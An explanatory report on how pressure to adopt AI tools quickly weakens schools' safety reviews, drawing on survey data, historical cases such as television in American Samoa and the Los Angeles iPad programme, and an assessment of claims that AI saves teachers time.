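# How adoption pressure weakens safety checks on new AI tools in schools

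## How schools choose AI tools, and where safety checks belong

Schools use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan lessons, tutor pupils, mark written work and scan what children type on school laptops. Schools get some of these tools through contracts and some through updates to software they already have, but many come into use because a teacher or pupil opened a free website. Most are new and few have a proven record in classrooms, yet many people urge schools to adopt them soon, often promising that they save time. Checks before and during use are the main protection for pupils and staff. It is still unclear how much the pressure to adopt tools quickly weakens those checks, and how much other factors do.

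In the United States, the buyer is usually a school district, the local public body that runs schools. Through a process called procurement, the district chooses a tool, contracts with the company that supplies it (the vendor) and pays for it.

Adoption pressure is anything that makes it harder for decision-makers to delay or refuse a tool, whatever its merits. It can come from rivals' purchases, funding deadlines, political promises, staff shortages or free offers. For example, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent press report that Google plans to turn off search for schools that block AI entirely. A district with doubts about chatbots would then have to consider the loss of a search engine, which has no bearing on whether the chatbots are safe.

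Safety diligence means that a school system checks, before and during use, whether a tool could harm pupils or staff, and is ready to act on the results. A district that reviews a tool thoroughly but ignores the findings does not meet this definition. Premature deployment means putting a tool into general use before completing the checks that its risks call for. A program that flags children as suicidal needs more checks than a spelling game because its risks are greater.

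A perceived productivity gain is the time savings or learning gains that users, buyers or sellers believe a tool produces, as distinct from what a controlled comparison measures. In the survey behind CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a report from an association of school technology leaders, 74% of respondents saw potential for AI to improve productivity, up from 43% a year earlier.

### The tools and the harm they can do

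Teacher assistants draft lesson plans, worksheets and comments on pupils' work. Pupil chatbots answer children's questions directly or give them feedback on their essays. Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI*, found both kinds in use while research on how AI helps students remained extremely limited. Adaptive textbooks adjust the next exercise based on a pupil's last answers. Monitoring software, which looks for signs of danger in pupils' accounts or in camera footage, is already common. In CoSN's survey, 38% of districts used AI tools to monitor student safety, and 41% used AI with cameras.

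Data exposure is the harm districts know best, and staff can cause it as well as vendors. In *Study*, a review of 122 district and school AI policies, Britten (2026) writes that most of the districts she works with ran greater risks from their own staff than from vendors, for example when employees shared special-education records without removing pupils' identities. Chatbots can also give children false or harmful content. Tools that mark or flag pupils can judge them unfairly. An Arizona State University researcher told Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) about a teacher whose pilot tool misread or penalised pupils who were still learning English. This single account is second-hand, but it describes a fault that a privacy review would not have caught. Pupils can also miss out on learning when a tool does work they needed to do themselves, and schools can waste money.

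### Why a school is an unusual buyer

The users are children, who cannot judge a product's risks and mostly cannot opt out of a lesson. The people who sign the contract seldom use the product themselves, so a bad tool causes them little daily trouble. Users also have little say in state guidance. Memon and colleagues found students among the contributors to only five state guidance documents on AI, and parents among the contributors to none.

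Schools buy AI tools with public money, so they have to follow purchasing rules, keep records and work with budgets that expire. But the purchasing rules apply only when a school spends money. A free tool can reach a classroom without a purchase order, and so without any review that a purchase order would trigger. Most districts have tried to close this gap. In CoSN's survey, 65% required a review by information technology (IT) staff before anyone used a free tool, 61% kept a list of approved apps, and 14% had no process at all. One respondent pointed out that a process on paper may not be followed in practice. Chicago's school system has gone further and blocks unapproved AI products on its network, according to Stateline. Even that may not keep all of them out. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that switching off generative AI (software that produces text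 or images on request) across a whole district is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

### The chain of decisions

Choosing an AI tool carefully takes six steps. Job titles and spending limits vary by state and district, but this is the usual division of labour in the United States.

| Step | What the district has to settle | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a need | Which problem the tool should solve, and whether software is the answer | Curriculum heads and principals; the superintendent (the district's chief executive) for large projects |
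| Testing the claimed benefit | Which studies support the vendor's claim, and with which pupils | Curriculum staff; a research office where one exists |
| Vetting product and vendor | How the tool handles data and content, and whether the company is sound | The technology director, with legal, privacy and purchasing staff |
| Piloting | Whether the tool works and does no harm in a few classrooms | Principals and teachers run the pilot; central staff judge it |
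| Accepting the remaining risk | Whether to go ahead, and with what limits | The superintendent for small contracts; the school board, usually elected, for large ones |
| Monitoring and withdrawing | Whether the tool still deserves its approval, and when to stop | Technology and curriculum staff watch; the superintendent or board stops it |

The timing of a safety check matters because rejecting a tool gets harder as adoption proceeds. Before signing a contract, a district can walk away easily. Afterwards, it has to write off money, disappoint teachers who have built lessons around the tool, and admit a mistake in public, so the same check meets more resistance.

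Sumner County Schools in Tennessee began looking at AI tools with a specific problem in mind, its superintendent told Stateline: middle-school reading scores had stopped rising. By the superintendent's account, the district tried Coursemojo, an AI literacy tool, in one sixth-grade classroom for five days, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and afterwards kept it. Both trials were pilots, meaning limited use of a tool for a fixed time to inform a decision on wider use. If a district chooses by chance which half of its classrooms gets the tool, the pilot is also a randomised controlled trial, a study that assigns people or schools by chance to use a tool or not, so that researchers can credit later differences to the tool. Some authorities set an evidence standard, a rule on what kind of study must exist before anyone may buy, fund or recommend a product.

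Vetting has the most established routine of any step. In most cases, Stateline reports, a vendor signs a data processing agreement, fills in a security questionnaire and goes through legal, privacy and security reviews. Allentown, a large urban district in Pennsylvania, also requires that chat logs remain the district's property and that the vendor not sell pupils' data or train AI models on it. These checks all concern data and law, and districts give less attention to whether the tool teaches anything. In CoSN's survey, 55% of districts required vendors to supply information on safety and 41% on the evidence behind the design. Nearly a third (31%) required no information on safety, evidence, usability, accessibility or fit with other systems.

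Risk acceptance is the decision, by a named person or body, to go ahead with the risks that remain after the checks. Unless someone is named, nobody has to answer for the decision later. The person who best understands the technical risks is often, but not always, involved in the decision. Of CoSN's respondents, 52% were on the superintendent's senior team, 11% gave advice but did not decide, and 5% said their leaders did not consult them. One respondent complained that supervisors and directors still buy technology without doing any research.

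At the last step, a district can drop a product, or a public authority can impose a moratorium, a temporary halt to a use or purchase while it writes rules. Some of the restrictions covered in *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) were moratoriums.

Other countries handle more of this process nationally. In England, schools and academy trusts (charities that run groups of state schools) buy most of their own software, but the Department for Education publishes safety expectations for generative AI products, which provide a common standard for part of the vetting. South Korea centralises more. Its schools choose textbooks from lists that public authorities have approved, and the AI textbooks that the education ministry launched in 2025 went through a national review. A central check can spare thousands of small schools a job they would do badly, but if pressure weakens that check,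 every school is left with the same gap.

### Use, rules and the capacity to check

Pupils and teachers took up AI faster than schools wrote rules for it. MeriTalk reported that the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, according to the research institute RAND. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (Diliberti, 2026) found that use was still rising fast among teenagers and parents in 2026, so part of the demand on schools comes from home. *AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed a RAND survey of nearly 2,000 public school teachers, found that 68.9% used AI tools in their work in autumn 2025. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reported a higher figure, 85% of teachers in the 2024–25 school year, from the Center for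 Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The center's survey probably counted lighter use. Only about half of the teachers in it had received any training or information on AI from their school.

Estimates of how many schools have an AI policy depend heavily on who is asked. Among CoSN's technology leaders, 79% said in early 2026 that their district had AI guidelines, up from 57% in 2025. In a 2025 RAND survey, 45% of principals reported a school or district policy (eSchool News, 2026). Yocam and colleagues found that 34.5% of teachers reported a policy and another 25.8% did not know. Some of this spread comes from timing, since districts were writing policies throughout the period, and some from CoSN's sample of 607 leaders who chose to answer an emailed questionnaire. But the gap was wider still in Gallup's survey of 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026, which overlapped with CoSN's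 fieldwork. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18% had received formal guidance from administrators on any of ten work tasks and 34% had received no guidance of any kind. Many district guidelines evidently do not reach teachers.

AI policies also tend to focus on cheating. In a sample that was not nationally representative, Britten found that 65% of policies were written mainly for students, and that they left procurement questions largely unanswered. Similarly, CoSN found that 46% of districts had updated their academic integrity rules for AI, while 19% had updated their rules for adopting teaching materials and technology. So a district can truthfully report having an AI policy even if it has no rules for buying AI tools.

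State education departments have tried to help by publishing AI guidance. Memon and colleagues compared 36 of these documents, totaling 1,539 pages, from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Two researchers recorded which topics each document addressed. Procurement or implementation appeared in 78% of the documents and vendor evaluation in 83%, but a passing sentence counted as much as a full scoring sheet, and the researchers judged that many states gave no practical advice on either task. Montana, Michigan and North Carolina do supply rubrics that a district can use without changes. Only 33% of the documents addressed IT staff, who will do much of the vetting, and 47% dealt with funding or budgets.

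In the same study, Memon and colleagues found that 86% of the documents mentioned preparation for work, often in urgent terms, but they found no matching urgency about building capacity or assigning responsibility. Even Oklahoma, which assigns policy and assessment to "District Technology Teams", does not say which jobs are accountable. Alabama is a partial exception, with a template for a risk register that names the people responsible. State guidance is not binding and seems to have limited reach. Of Britten's 122 districts and schools, 63% were in states with official guidance, but 15.6% referred to it in their own policies.

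Many districts also lack the staff to review AI tools. CoSN found that 78% of districts with fewer than 1,750 pupils had one to three IT staff to handle everything from broken laptops to network security. Across districts of all sizes, 65% lacked enough staff for cybersecurity and 58% lacked enough to support the technology used in teaching. Yet the average district had access to 3,001 digital tools, according to a count by Instructure, which sells the learning platform Canvas. Stateline reports that students and educators used about four of those tools on average. At two hours per review, checking all 3,001 would take one person about three years. No small district will do that, and it would be a poor use of time. Districts have to rank tools by risk and use, and they need someone with time to do it.

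### Pressure and its rivals

The causal claim is that adoption pressure weakens safety checks, and that weaker checks lead to premature deployment. Noguera and Irfan (2026) write in *Don't Sign an AI Contract for Your District Without Asking These Questions* that districts across the country face this pressure, and a co-founder of Coursemojo told Stateline that some districts feel behind if they are not actively implementing AI. Neither statement shows that pressure removed a check, and a bad outcome would not show it either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) describes opaque and insufficiently tested tools that increasingly shape pupils' results, but we would expect to see such tools under any of the explanations below.

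Besides adoption pressure, the most obvious explanation for skipped checks is that districts have too few staff to review tools, and the figures on capacity give this real support. If it is right, districts will skip checks whether or not a purchase is urgent, small districts will do worse than large ones, and hiring a reviewer will help even if the deadlines stay. A shortage of teachers, however, counts as adoption pressure, because it makes a labour-saving tool harder to refuse. A district can easily be short of both teachers and reviewers.

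The effect of missing information is harder to separate from the effect of pressure. Stanford's SCALE Initiative, which studies school policy, reviewed more than 1,100 papers on AI in schools and found that only 20 measured a tool's effect on students or teachers, K-12 Dive reported. A district that asks for evidence will often learn that none exists. This explains why the district doesn't know whether the tool works, but not why it buys the tool instead of waiting or running a small trial. Pressure may influence that decision.

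Fraud is a different problem because the buyer did ask, but the vendor gave false answers. Los Angeles's "Ed" chatbot may be an example, since the founder of the company that made it was later charged with fraud. Whether a weak safety check is also to blame in such a case depends on whether a competent, unhurried review would have caught the lie.

The most telling evidence of pressure is an existing check that someone was able to carry out but the district skipped, shortened or overruled to meet a date. Surveys almost never capture this because they count policies and staff at one moment. Dated records can, such as a contract signed before the privacy review was finished, a purchase approved halfway through the pilot, or a warning from the technology office followed by an email about a launch event. A comparison within one district is even better evidence. If the same office completed a review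 for a product with no deadline but dropped the same review for one with a deadline, staffing alone cannot explain the difference.

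## Recognising adoption pressure in earlier waves of classroom technology

American schools have been buying machines for about a century on the promise that they would save effort. In *Teachers and Machines* (1986), Larry Cuban, a Stanford historian of education and former superintendent, argued that much of educators' passion for technology may come from a dream of productivity, in which pupils take in more information while teachers put in the same effort or less. Film, radio, television and the desktop computer each revived that dream.

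*The Truth About Technology* (Cuban, 1993) describes the sequence that new classroom technologies usually followed. Promoters promised a revolution, but only a limited number of machines reached classrooms. Teachers grew disillusioned because they could seldom use the equipment, researchers found small effects on learning, and critics blamed the teachers. Then the next invention came along. In this sequence, the research came after the purchase, so it could not inform the decision to buy.

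In *Futures That Never Happened*, the historians Tyack and Hansot (1985) tracked 50 years of references to technology in *Education Index*, a guide to education journals. Articles on radio, film, television and programmed instruction (lessons in small steps, each with immediate feedback) tended to peak and decline in waves of four to eight years, as enthusiasm moved from one technology to the next. However, these counts measured attention, which turned out to be a poor guide to what schools bought.

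### Film and radio

Thomas Edison claimed in 1922 that films would revolutionise education, according to the website Educational Technology Debate. *Technology and Its Continual Rise and Fall* (Trotter, 1999) quotes an Ohio enthusiast who, in a journal in 1930, called the motion picture "undoubtedly a timesaver" because it spared pupils the mechanics of reading. In the same journal that year, the Ohio superintendent Emerson Jarvis recommended radio lessons to update textbooks and fill gaps in teachers' knowledge, but he warned against enthusiasts who expected a loudspeaker to replace the teacher within 20 or 30 years.

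The people pressing for these machines had mixed motives. Tyack and Hansot list salesmen, academics who believed in the method, foundation officials who wanted quick results, and audio-visual specialists whose careers depended on the equipment. Some teachers hoped the machines would motivate reluctant pupils.

Despite a decade of bold promises, schools bought very little. A 1936 survey of 21,000 districts found about 6,000 silent-film projectors, 450 sound projectors and 11,000 radios. That is less than one projector for every three districts and about one radio for every two, and nobody recorded how many worked. The Depression must explain part of this. Still, most districts had not deployed anything, so the promises had not led to premature deployment on any scale.

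Historians disagree about why the machines that did arrive saw little use. Cuban thinks they were badly suited to the way teachers work. *Media in the Classroom*, an alternative history of the same technologies, attributes the low use more to poor films and programmes than to the devices. These problems need different checks, since a reviewer can judge content at a desk but has to watch lessons to see whether a device suits teachers' work.

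### Television, and the case of American Samoa

The argument for television was stronger. Trotter reports that many administrators in the 1950s hoped broadcast lessons would let them cope with the postwar baby boom without hiring huge numbers of teachers. The Ford Foundation supported one of the best systems, in Hagerstown, Maryland. But schools had to match their timetables to the broadcasts, and many teachers feared for their jobs. In 1961, after ten years of enthusiasm in the journals, the average district owned 1.65 television sets. Schools that had tried television quietly dropped it when the grants ended.

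American Samoa, a US territory in the South Pacific, went much further. Audrey Watters, a writer on the history of education technology, describes this on her blog Hack Education (2015), drawing on a 1981 book by the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm and his colleagues. When H. Rex Lee became governor in 1961, most elementary schools were one-room shelters without walls, and no local teacher held a mainland teaching certificate. Lee, who believed in television, obtained $40,000 from Congress for a feasibility study and gave the job to the National Association of Educational Broadcasters. In January 1962 it recommended that television become the main form of instruction. By Watters's account, nobody seriously considered alternatives such as training the teachers.

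Besides advising, the broadcasters' association held contracts with the Samoan government from 1961 to 1965, which are now in the archive Unlocking the Airwaves. NAEB (1965) reported in its newsletter that its board had commended the association's project head for successfully completing the first phase. The same organisation had therefore judged whether television would work, helped to install it and praised the result, and an auditor today would want a second opinion on all three.

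Lee said there was "no time for waiting" after 60 years of neglect. Congress supplied roughly $4.75 million for the studios and new schools, and the station went on air in October 1964, when builders had finished four of the 26 schools. Time reported that the whole school system had gone over to television. The studios turned out about 170 programmes a week, and each studio teacher had to produce 10 to 15 of them. Pupils watched for about two hours a day, but the broadcasts governed the rest of the day too, because classroom teachers received instructions on what to do before, during and after each one. Worksheets often arrived long after the lesson. The feasibility study had advised teaching pupils to read in Samoan first, yet most studio teachers came from the mainland, and the curriculum assumed that pupils would learn in English after third grade.

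Early opinion of television teaching in Samoa was good. Spectrum's *TV in Samoa* reports that after a year, officials said television got "more mileage" out of the available talent, and a reporter for the Alicia Patterson Foundation found in 1968 that most people he met favoured it. Four years after the launch, according to Watters, President Lyndon Johnson declared that Samoan children were "learning twice as fast as they once did". He could not have known this, because nobody had collected usable baseline scores before the broadcasts began. Nobody systematically asked teachers and pupils for their views until 1972, when 70.6% of fifth graders and 23.5% of twelfth graders said they learned better with television.

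In 1973, policymakers let teachers decide whether to use a broadcast. By 1975 the high schools had stopped using television for lessons, and by 1979 the studios made only one series. The governor's office was also cutting back on television, so teachers' choices do not explain the whole decline. But the timing suggests that many teachers had been using the broadcasts because they had to.

It is less clear that the project failed than its reputation implies. In a 1974 letter printed in the record of a U.S. congressional hearing, Schramm objected to a congresswoman's remark that television had failed in Samoa. He had gathered all the hard data he could find and found no evidence that pupils of the same ability did better or worse than in 1964. He did think the school system had improved in important respects. He also thought it was probably a mistake to start in every grade within two years,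 when most such systems begin with one grade at a time. He attributed that decision partly to urgency and guilt over past neglect, but more to a strong Samoan norm that all children should go forward together.

The governor's haste explains why television broadcasts began before the schools in American Samoa were ready. It probably also explains why nobody tested the pupils first, which would have taken weeks and cost little compared with the studios. But adoption pressure does not explain every choice, and the money was not all wasted. Enthusiasm for television helped persuade Congress to raise spending on the schools from $50 a pupil in 1961 to $1,041 in 1980.

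### Teaching machines and desktop computers

In 1924 the psychologist Sidney Pressey built an "Automatic Teacher" that gave pupils multiple-choice questions and recorded their answers. Three decades later, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner designed his own machine. In a passage quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he promised that machines could teach the same material in "half the time with half the effort". He called this a conservative estimate, and he based it on research he described as exploratory.

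Neither Pressey nor Skinner sold many teaching machines. In *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, Watters says that Pressey was trying to sell his device during the Great Depression, when people preferred to spend money on people. Skinner could not convince manufacturers that schools were a lucrative market. That changed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, because the US government feared falling behind and began to pay for school technology. Tyack and Hansot include the Depression among the threats that made school reform urgent. Both accounts can be right despite the apparent contradiction, because reform could be urgent even when there was little money for machines.

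In the late 1960s, many districts used new federal funds to buy language laboratories, films and audio-visual equipment, and the use of technology probably rose. Programmed instruction gave ambiguous results for both motivation and learning, and teachers complained of broken equipment in closets. Watters adds that the first pupils to try teaching machines were amazed, then bored about three weeks later. If she is right, a five-day trial like the first one in Sumner County would end while pupils were still impressed.

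Schools bought desktop computers in large numbers, which broke the earlier pattern in one respect. According to Cuban, 18% of schools had computers in 1981 and 98% had them ten years later, while pupils per computer fell from 125 to 18. Reformers pointed to changes in the workplace, and Tyack and Hansot mention fear of Japanese competition. Yet pupils who used computers averaged little more than an hour a week, about 4% of teaching time. In 1985 high schools used about two-thirds of their computer time for programming or computer literacy courses, and elementary schools used 40% of theirs for drill. The US government published the results of its large randomised trial of classroom software only in 2007, long after almost every school had computers.

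Cuban summed up the 1980s as "Computer meets classroom; classroom wins." He thought machines saw little use when they didn't suit schools that group pupils by age and teach separate subjects in short periods, or most adults' belief that teaching means telling. He put little of the outcome down to money, training or indifferent administrators. He still expected slow growth, with teachers gradually mixing old and new methods. By 1999 he was telling Trotter that digital technology was clearly more powerful than film, radio or television because it was interactive. During the COVID pandemic most districts gave every pupil a device, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier waves that computers would fade away.

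### The Los Angeles iPads

In 2013 the Los Angeles Unified School District, with about 650,000 pupils, set out to give every pupil and teacher a tablet. LA School Report put the cost at $1.3 billion. *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014), an outside evaluation by the non-profit American Institutes for Research, gives an unusually complete record of what followed. It lists the district's aims as more engaging lessons, support for the Common Core (shared standards in maths and English), and equal access to technology for poorer pupils. Two outside demands added urgency. New state tests, taken on computers, were due in 2015, and federal civil rights officials had identified 29 of the first 47 schools as having inequitable teaching resources.

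The timetable was very short. The first schools would get iPads in August 2013, more in January 2014, and the rest in autumn 2014. The school board approved a $50 million contract with Apple for the first phase on 18 June 2013. The district hired a project director in July. Deliveries began in August, at the same time as the teachers' training.

The tablets came with a digital curriculum that the publisher Pearson was still writing. EdSurge (2014) reported that the app had no high school maths course and was missing parts of the English course. Staff who supported the schools told the evaluators that large parts of the content did not exist yet. One teacher pointed out that the curriculum had not been available over the summer, when teachers plan their year.

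The district's funding source made it harder to train teachers. The district paid with bonds meant for school construction, and an oversight committee ruled that it could spend bond money on devices bundled with a curriculum but not on textbooks or teacher training. The 14 specialists hired to help schools could therefore work only with each school's leadership team, which included at most a tenth of its teachers.

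Security failed within weeks, when pupils at three high schools deleted the management software, and with it the web filter, from 185 iPads in September. The district collected every device at those schools, stopped pupils elsewhere from taking theirs home, and installed an upgrade that users could not remove. It also let secondary principals postpone deliveries. Four middle schools waited until January, but deliveries to another 22 schools went ahead that autumn. Because of the ban on taking devices home, schools had to hand out, collect and guard thousands of tablets, and staff at three high schools said this took time away from teaching.

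The board then slowed the project down. In November 2013 it ordered a trial of laptops in other high schools, a review of the project's practices and an outside evaluation. The superintendent, John Deasy, had already proposed a longer schedule. Most second-phase schools had to wait until autumn 2014. Margolin and colleagues thought the delay may have helped, since staff could give the first schools more attention and prepare wireless networks at the next ones.

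In May 2014 the evaluators observed 192 classrooms in the programme and saw the Pearson curriculum in use in one. Newspapers widely reported the figure as one in 245, which included 53 classrooms in comparison schools outside the programme. Observers did see iPads in use in 48% of the programme's classrooms, and 82% of pupils' devices connected to the district's network during a month that spring. Pupils' most popular downloads were YouTube, the music service Pandora, a game called Subway Surf and Snapchat.

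Education Week (2014) reported that Deasy had exchanged extensive emails with Apple and Pearson before the formal bidding, and that he halted the contract in August 2014. By then the district had bought 109,000 iPads, 62,000 of them with the Pearson curriculum. Deasy resigned under pressure that October, and the district gave up the $1.3 billion plan as too expensive and unsustainable, according to Government Technology. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that the FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts but closed the case without charges.

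The halt left 27 schools with iPads for their teachers and none for their pupils. Margolin, Heppen and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative*, found in the second year that teachers mostly used the technology to address the whole class, for example by projecting an assignment. The researchers left out their planned question about pupils' results because the programme kept changing, so after two years the evaluation still had no finding for the district on whether pupils had learned more.

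The timeline is good evidence that pressure weakened the checks. The board signed before anyone had been hired to run the project, and the district distributed a curriculum that its author had not finished. One support specialist described the early goal as "just get the devices out". Staff shortage also mattered. A district leader said there were so few staff that everyone, including the people responsible for training, had to work on deliveries. But the schedule largely caused that shortage, since the same staff could have served 47 schools over a longer period. Fraud adds little to the explanation, because the curriculum would still have been unfinished if the bidding had been clean.

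Poor management was a separate problem. In the second year, when deliveries were slower and Deasy was gone for most of the year, the district had a readiness checklist and a planning course for schools but did not tell them that either was a condition of getting devices. No school completed the course, and many completed the checklist only after the devices had arrived. A review by the US Department of Education, quoted by the Los Angeles blogger smf (2015), found no districtwide plan, goals or measures of success for technology in learning, gaps that a longer timetable would not have filled.

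### Signs a reader can look for now

The same few pressures turn up in wave after wave. Most of them leave traces in board papers, budgets and emails.

| Source of pressure | Earlier example | What to look for now |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher shortage | Administrators wanted television to cover the baby boom without mass hiring | A proposal that counts teachers' hours saved but cites no measurement |
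| Fear of falling behind | Sputnik in the 1950s, Japan in the 1980s | Board papers that give more space to rivals than to a local problem |
| Money with a deadline or a restriction | Los Angeles bonds paid for tablets but not for training | A contract signed just before a grant expires, or a budget for licences with nothing for review |
| A leader's public promise | Governor Lee's television system; Deasy's tablet for every pupil | A launch date announced before the pilot or privacy review ends |
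| Donated equipment or outside grants | Schools dropped television when grants ended | A free licence with no estimate of later costs, and no review because nobody raised a purchase order |

Watters sees the same fear of falling behind in talk of a "Sputnik moment" in AI, with China replacing the Soviet Union. Districts also face a related pressure to imitate their neighbours, which matters most when a board decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

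Any one of these signs is evidence only that pressure existed. Dated records are still needed to establish that it weakened a check. Some signs are also more serious than others. Film, radio and Skinner's machines had many enthusiasts but few buyers. The hasty deployments in Samoa and Los Angeles each had a leader with a short timetable and money from outside the ordinary school budget. When both are present, a board has good reason to ask for the review in writing before it votes.

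### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most of these earlier failures wasted money and time but did limited harm to pupils, largely because teachers could ignore the equipment. Tyack and Hansot observed that teachers used what suited their routines and mostly ignored the rest. Reformers called this resistance, but it also worked as an unplanned safety check, protecting pupils from bad products even when the district's own review had failed.

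Some AI tools can put pupils at risk even when teachers don't use them. Monitoring software scans pupils' accounts whether or not any teacher looks at it, and a company can mishandle records from the day a district shares them. Peetz Stephens and colleagues report that a whistleblower at the company behind Los Angeles's "Ed" chatbot raised alarms about the handling of sensitive pupil data. A teacher could not have protected that data by avoiding Ed. A similar problem had already appeared on a smaller scale in the iPad programme, when pupils removed the web filter from their tablets even though hardly any teachers were using the curriculum on them.

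Samoa is the closest earlier parallel because teachers there could not opt out. For nine years the broadcast schedule set what they taught and when, and complaints that it left no room for pupils who needed longer on a topic changed little. A district that builds an AI tool into compulsory marking or placement would put its teachers in the same position. Low use would no longer reveal problems, so the district would have to find them another way.

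Teachers did not take up the Pearson curriculum, but most American teachers now use AI tools, often without formal guidance. The old expectation that teachers will hold back a new technology until it proves useful may therefore not hold for chatbots and lesson planners. Some of this use may reflect real benefits, but it may also mean that tools reach pupils before anyone has reviewed them.

### Whether the history picks its failures

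A defender of AI in schools could object, with some reason, that historians remember the failures and overlook the tools that worked. Tyack and Hansot themselves list lasting successes, including the blackboard, cheap paper, paperbacks and the hand-held calculator, and Trotter adds the mimeograph, the overhead projector and the video recorder. Extravagant praise does not prove that a tool will fail, since in 1841 an admirer of the blackboard ranked its inventor or introducer among the greatest benefactors of mankind. Nobody has the complete list of classroom technologies needed to calculate a true failure rate.

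Everill (2025), in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, points out that advocates of AI like to cite the calculator because it survived. By her account, its success was slow and uncertain. Early pocket models cost hundreds of dollars, but by 1976 some sold for $8 and pupils were bringing them to school. One administrator that year saw a danger in schools ignoring the question "because the kid has them anyway", which could also be said of chatbots. Teachers and parents argued for decades over whether calculators would damage basic arithmetic skills, and teachers kept asking for training on when to allow them.

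The tools that lasted tended to be cheap and simple, and they left the teacher in charge. Television became popular with teachers only when the video recorder let them choose when to use it. But this explanation was made after the fact, and it doesn't fit desktop computers well, which spread to nearly every school despite being neither cheap nor simple. The history is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular AI tool will prove useful, but better evidence of how schools decide. The missing baseline in Samoa and the unfinished curriculum in Los Angeles were already faults at the time of purchase, however the tools turned out.

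Schools also had time to assess calculators, which AI vendors rarely give them. Texas Instruments won the classroom market by working with teachers and textbook publishers, and it learned that teachers did not want the machines to keep changing. Its TI-84 Plus has stayed essentially the same since 2004, so a school that approved it then would still know what it had approved. An AI tool can change with an overnight update, so a review from last spring may no longer describe the product pupils are using.

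## Checking claims that a tool saves teachers time

Skinner promised teaching in "half the time". Sellers of AI tools now quote hours saved per week, which sounds more like a measurement, but the published figures range from 25 minutes to ten hours. Before relying on a figure, a board should find out whom the researchers asked, what they compared the tool with, which tasks they counted and who paid for the study.

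### Hours that teachers estimate

The best-known estimate is that American teachers who use AI at least weekly save 5.9 hours a week. It comes from Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey conducted with the Walton Family Foundation, a charitable funder of school projects. The sample is good, since Gallup questioned 2,232 public school teachers in March and April 2025 from a panel built to represent the whole country. Neither organisation sells classroom AI.

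The 5.9-hour figure is less reliable than the sample. Gallup asked how often each teacher used AI for each of nine tasks. For tasks where a teacher used it at least monthly, Gallup asked whether AI saved time, added time or made no difference, and by how many hours a week, to the nearest half hour. It trimmed the most extreme answers and added up the hours for six of the tasks: making worksheets, making assessments, adapting materials, grading and feedback, analysing pupils' results, and administration. It calculated its headline figure of six weeks a year by multiplying 5.9 hours by 37.4 working weeks and dividing by a contracted week of 37.5 hours.

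Nobody timed the work, and each teacher had to guess how long a worksheet would have taken without AI. Small errors add up over six tasks. A teacher who saves 15 minutes on each but rounds up to half an hour reports saving three hours instead of one and a half.

The six-week saving in the headline of Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* applies only to the 32% of teachers who used AI weekly, and they are probably the ones it suits best. Another 28% used it less often and 40% not at all. Averaged over all teachers, the saving was 2.3 hours in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 hours in schools without one. (Gallup calls this a 26% advantage, but 2.3 is about 35% more than 1.7.) The survey is more convincing evidence that AI saves users time than of how much it saves. Depending on the task, between 60% and 84% of users said AI saved them time, and at most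 7% said it took them more time.

Vendors' own surveys need more caution. SchoolAI's *Survey of 756 K-12 teachers shows time saved goes straight back* reports that, as of February 2026, the company's platform saved teachers seven hours a week, including 1.7 hours on lesson planning and 1.4 on grading. It mentions no comparison group. The survey may well have missed teachers who tried the platform and gave up on it, and including them would have lowered the average.

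The largest figure is from Northern Ireland, where 100 teachers tried Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for six months. Google's *How AI is giving Northern Ireland teachers time back* says the teachers reported saving an average of ten hours a week. Google supplied the technology, ran the pilot with the schools' technology service, and published the result, again without mentioning a comparison group. Ten hours is more than a quarter of the contracted week in Gallup's calculation. A saving that large should be detectable without a questionnaire, for example by recording when teachers go home.

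Oak National Academy, a government-funded body that publishes lesson materials for schools in England, claimed when it launched its AI lesson planner, Aila, that the tool saved teachers about three and a half hours a week. Booth reported in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant* that this figure came from qualitative research with around 60 teachers. A randomised trial later found a saving of 49 minutes.

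### Minutes that trials measured

The first of two trials in England tested ChatGPT. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, recruited 259 teachers who taught science to pupils aged 11 to 13 at 68 schools. They randomly assigned half the schools to use ChatGPT with a written guide, and asked the other half to avoid generative AI when preparing those lessons. The trial lasted ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. The researchers compared preparation time in weeks six to ten, once teachers had had time to learn the tool. Teachers in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week and the others 81.5, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

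Poet and Aston, two of the evaluators, report in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the trial counted only science lessons for two year groups, about five hours of teaching a week, and that teachers used ChatGPT for roughly a third of those lessons. If the same rate held for a teacher with 20 hours of lessons, the saving would be about 100 minutes a week. Even this generous extrapolation is under a third of Gallup's figure. A panel of science teachers who did not know the purpose of the study saw no difference in the quality of the lesson materials. But the panel had fewer samples than planned, and teachers had chosen which ones to send, so the panel could have missed a modest drop in quality.

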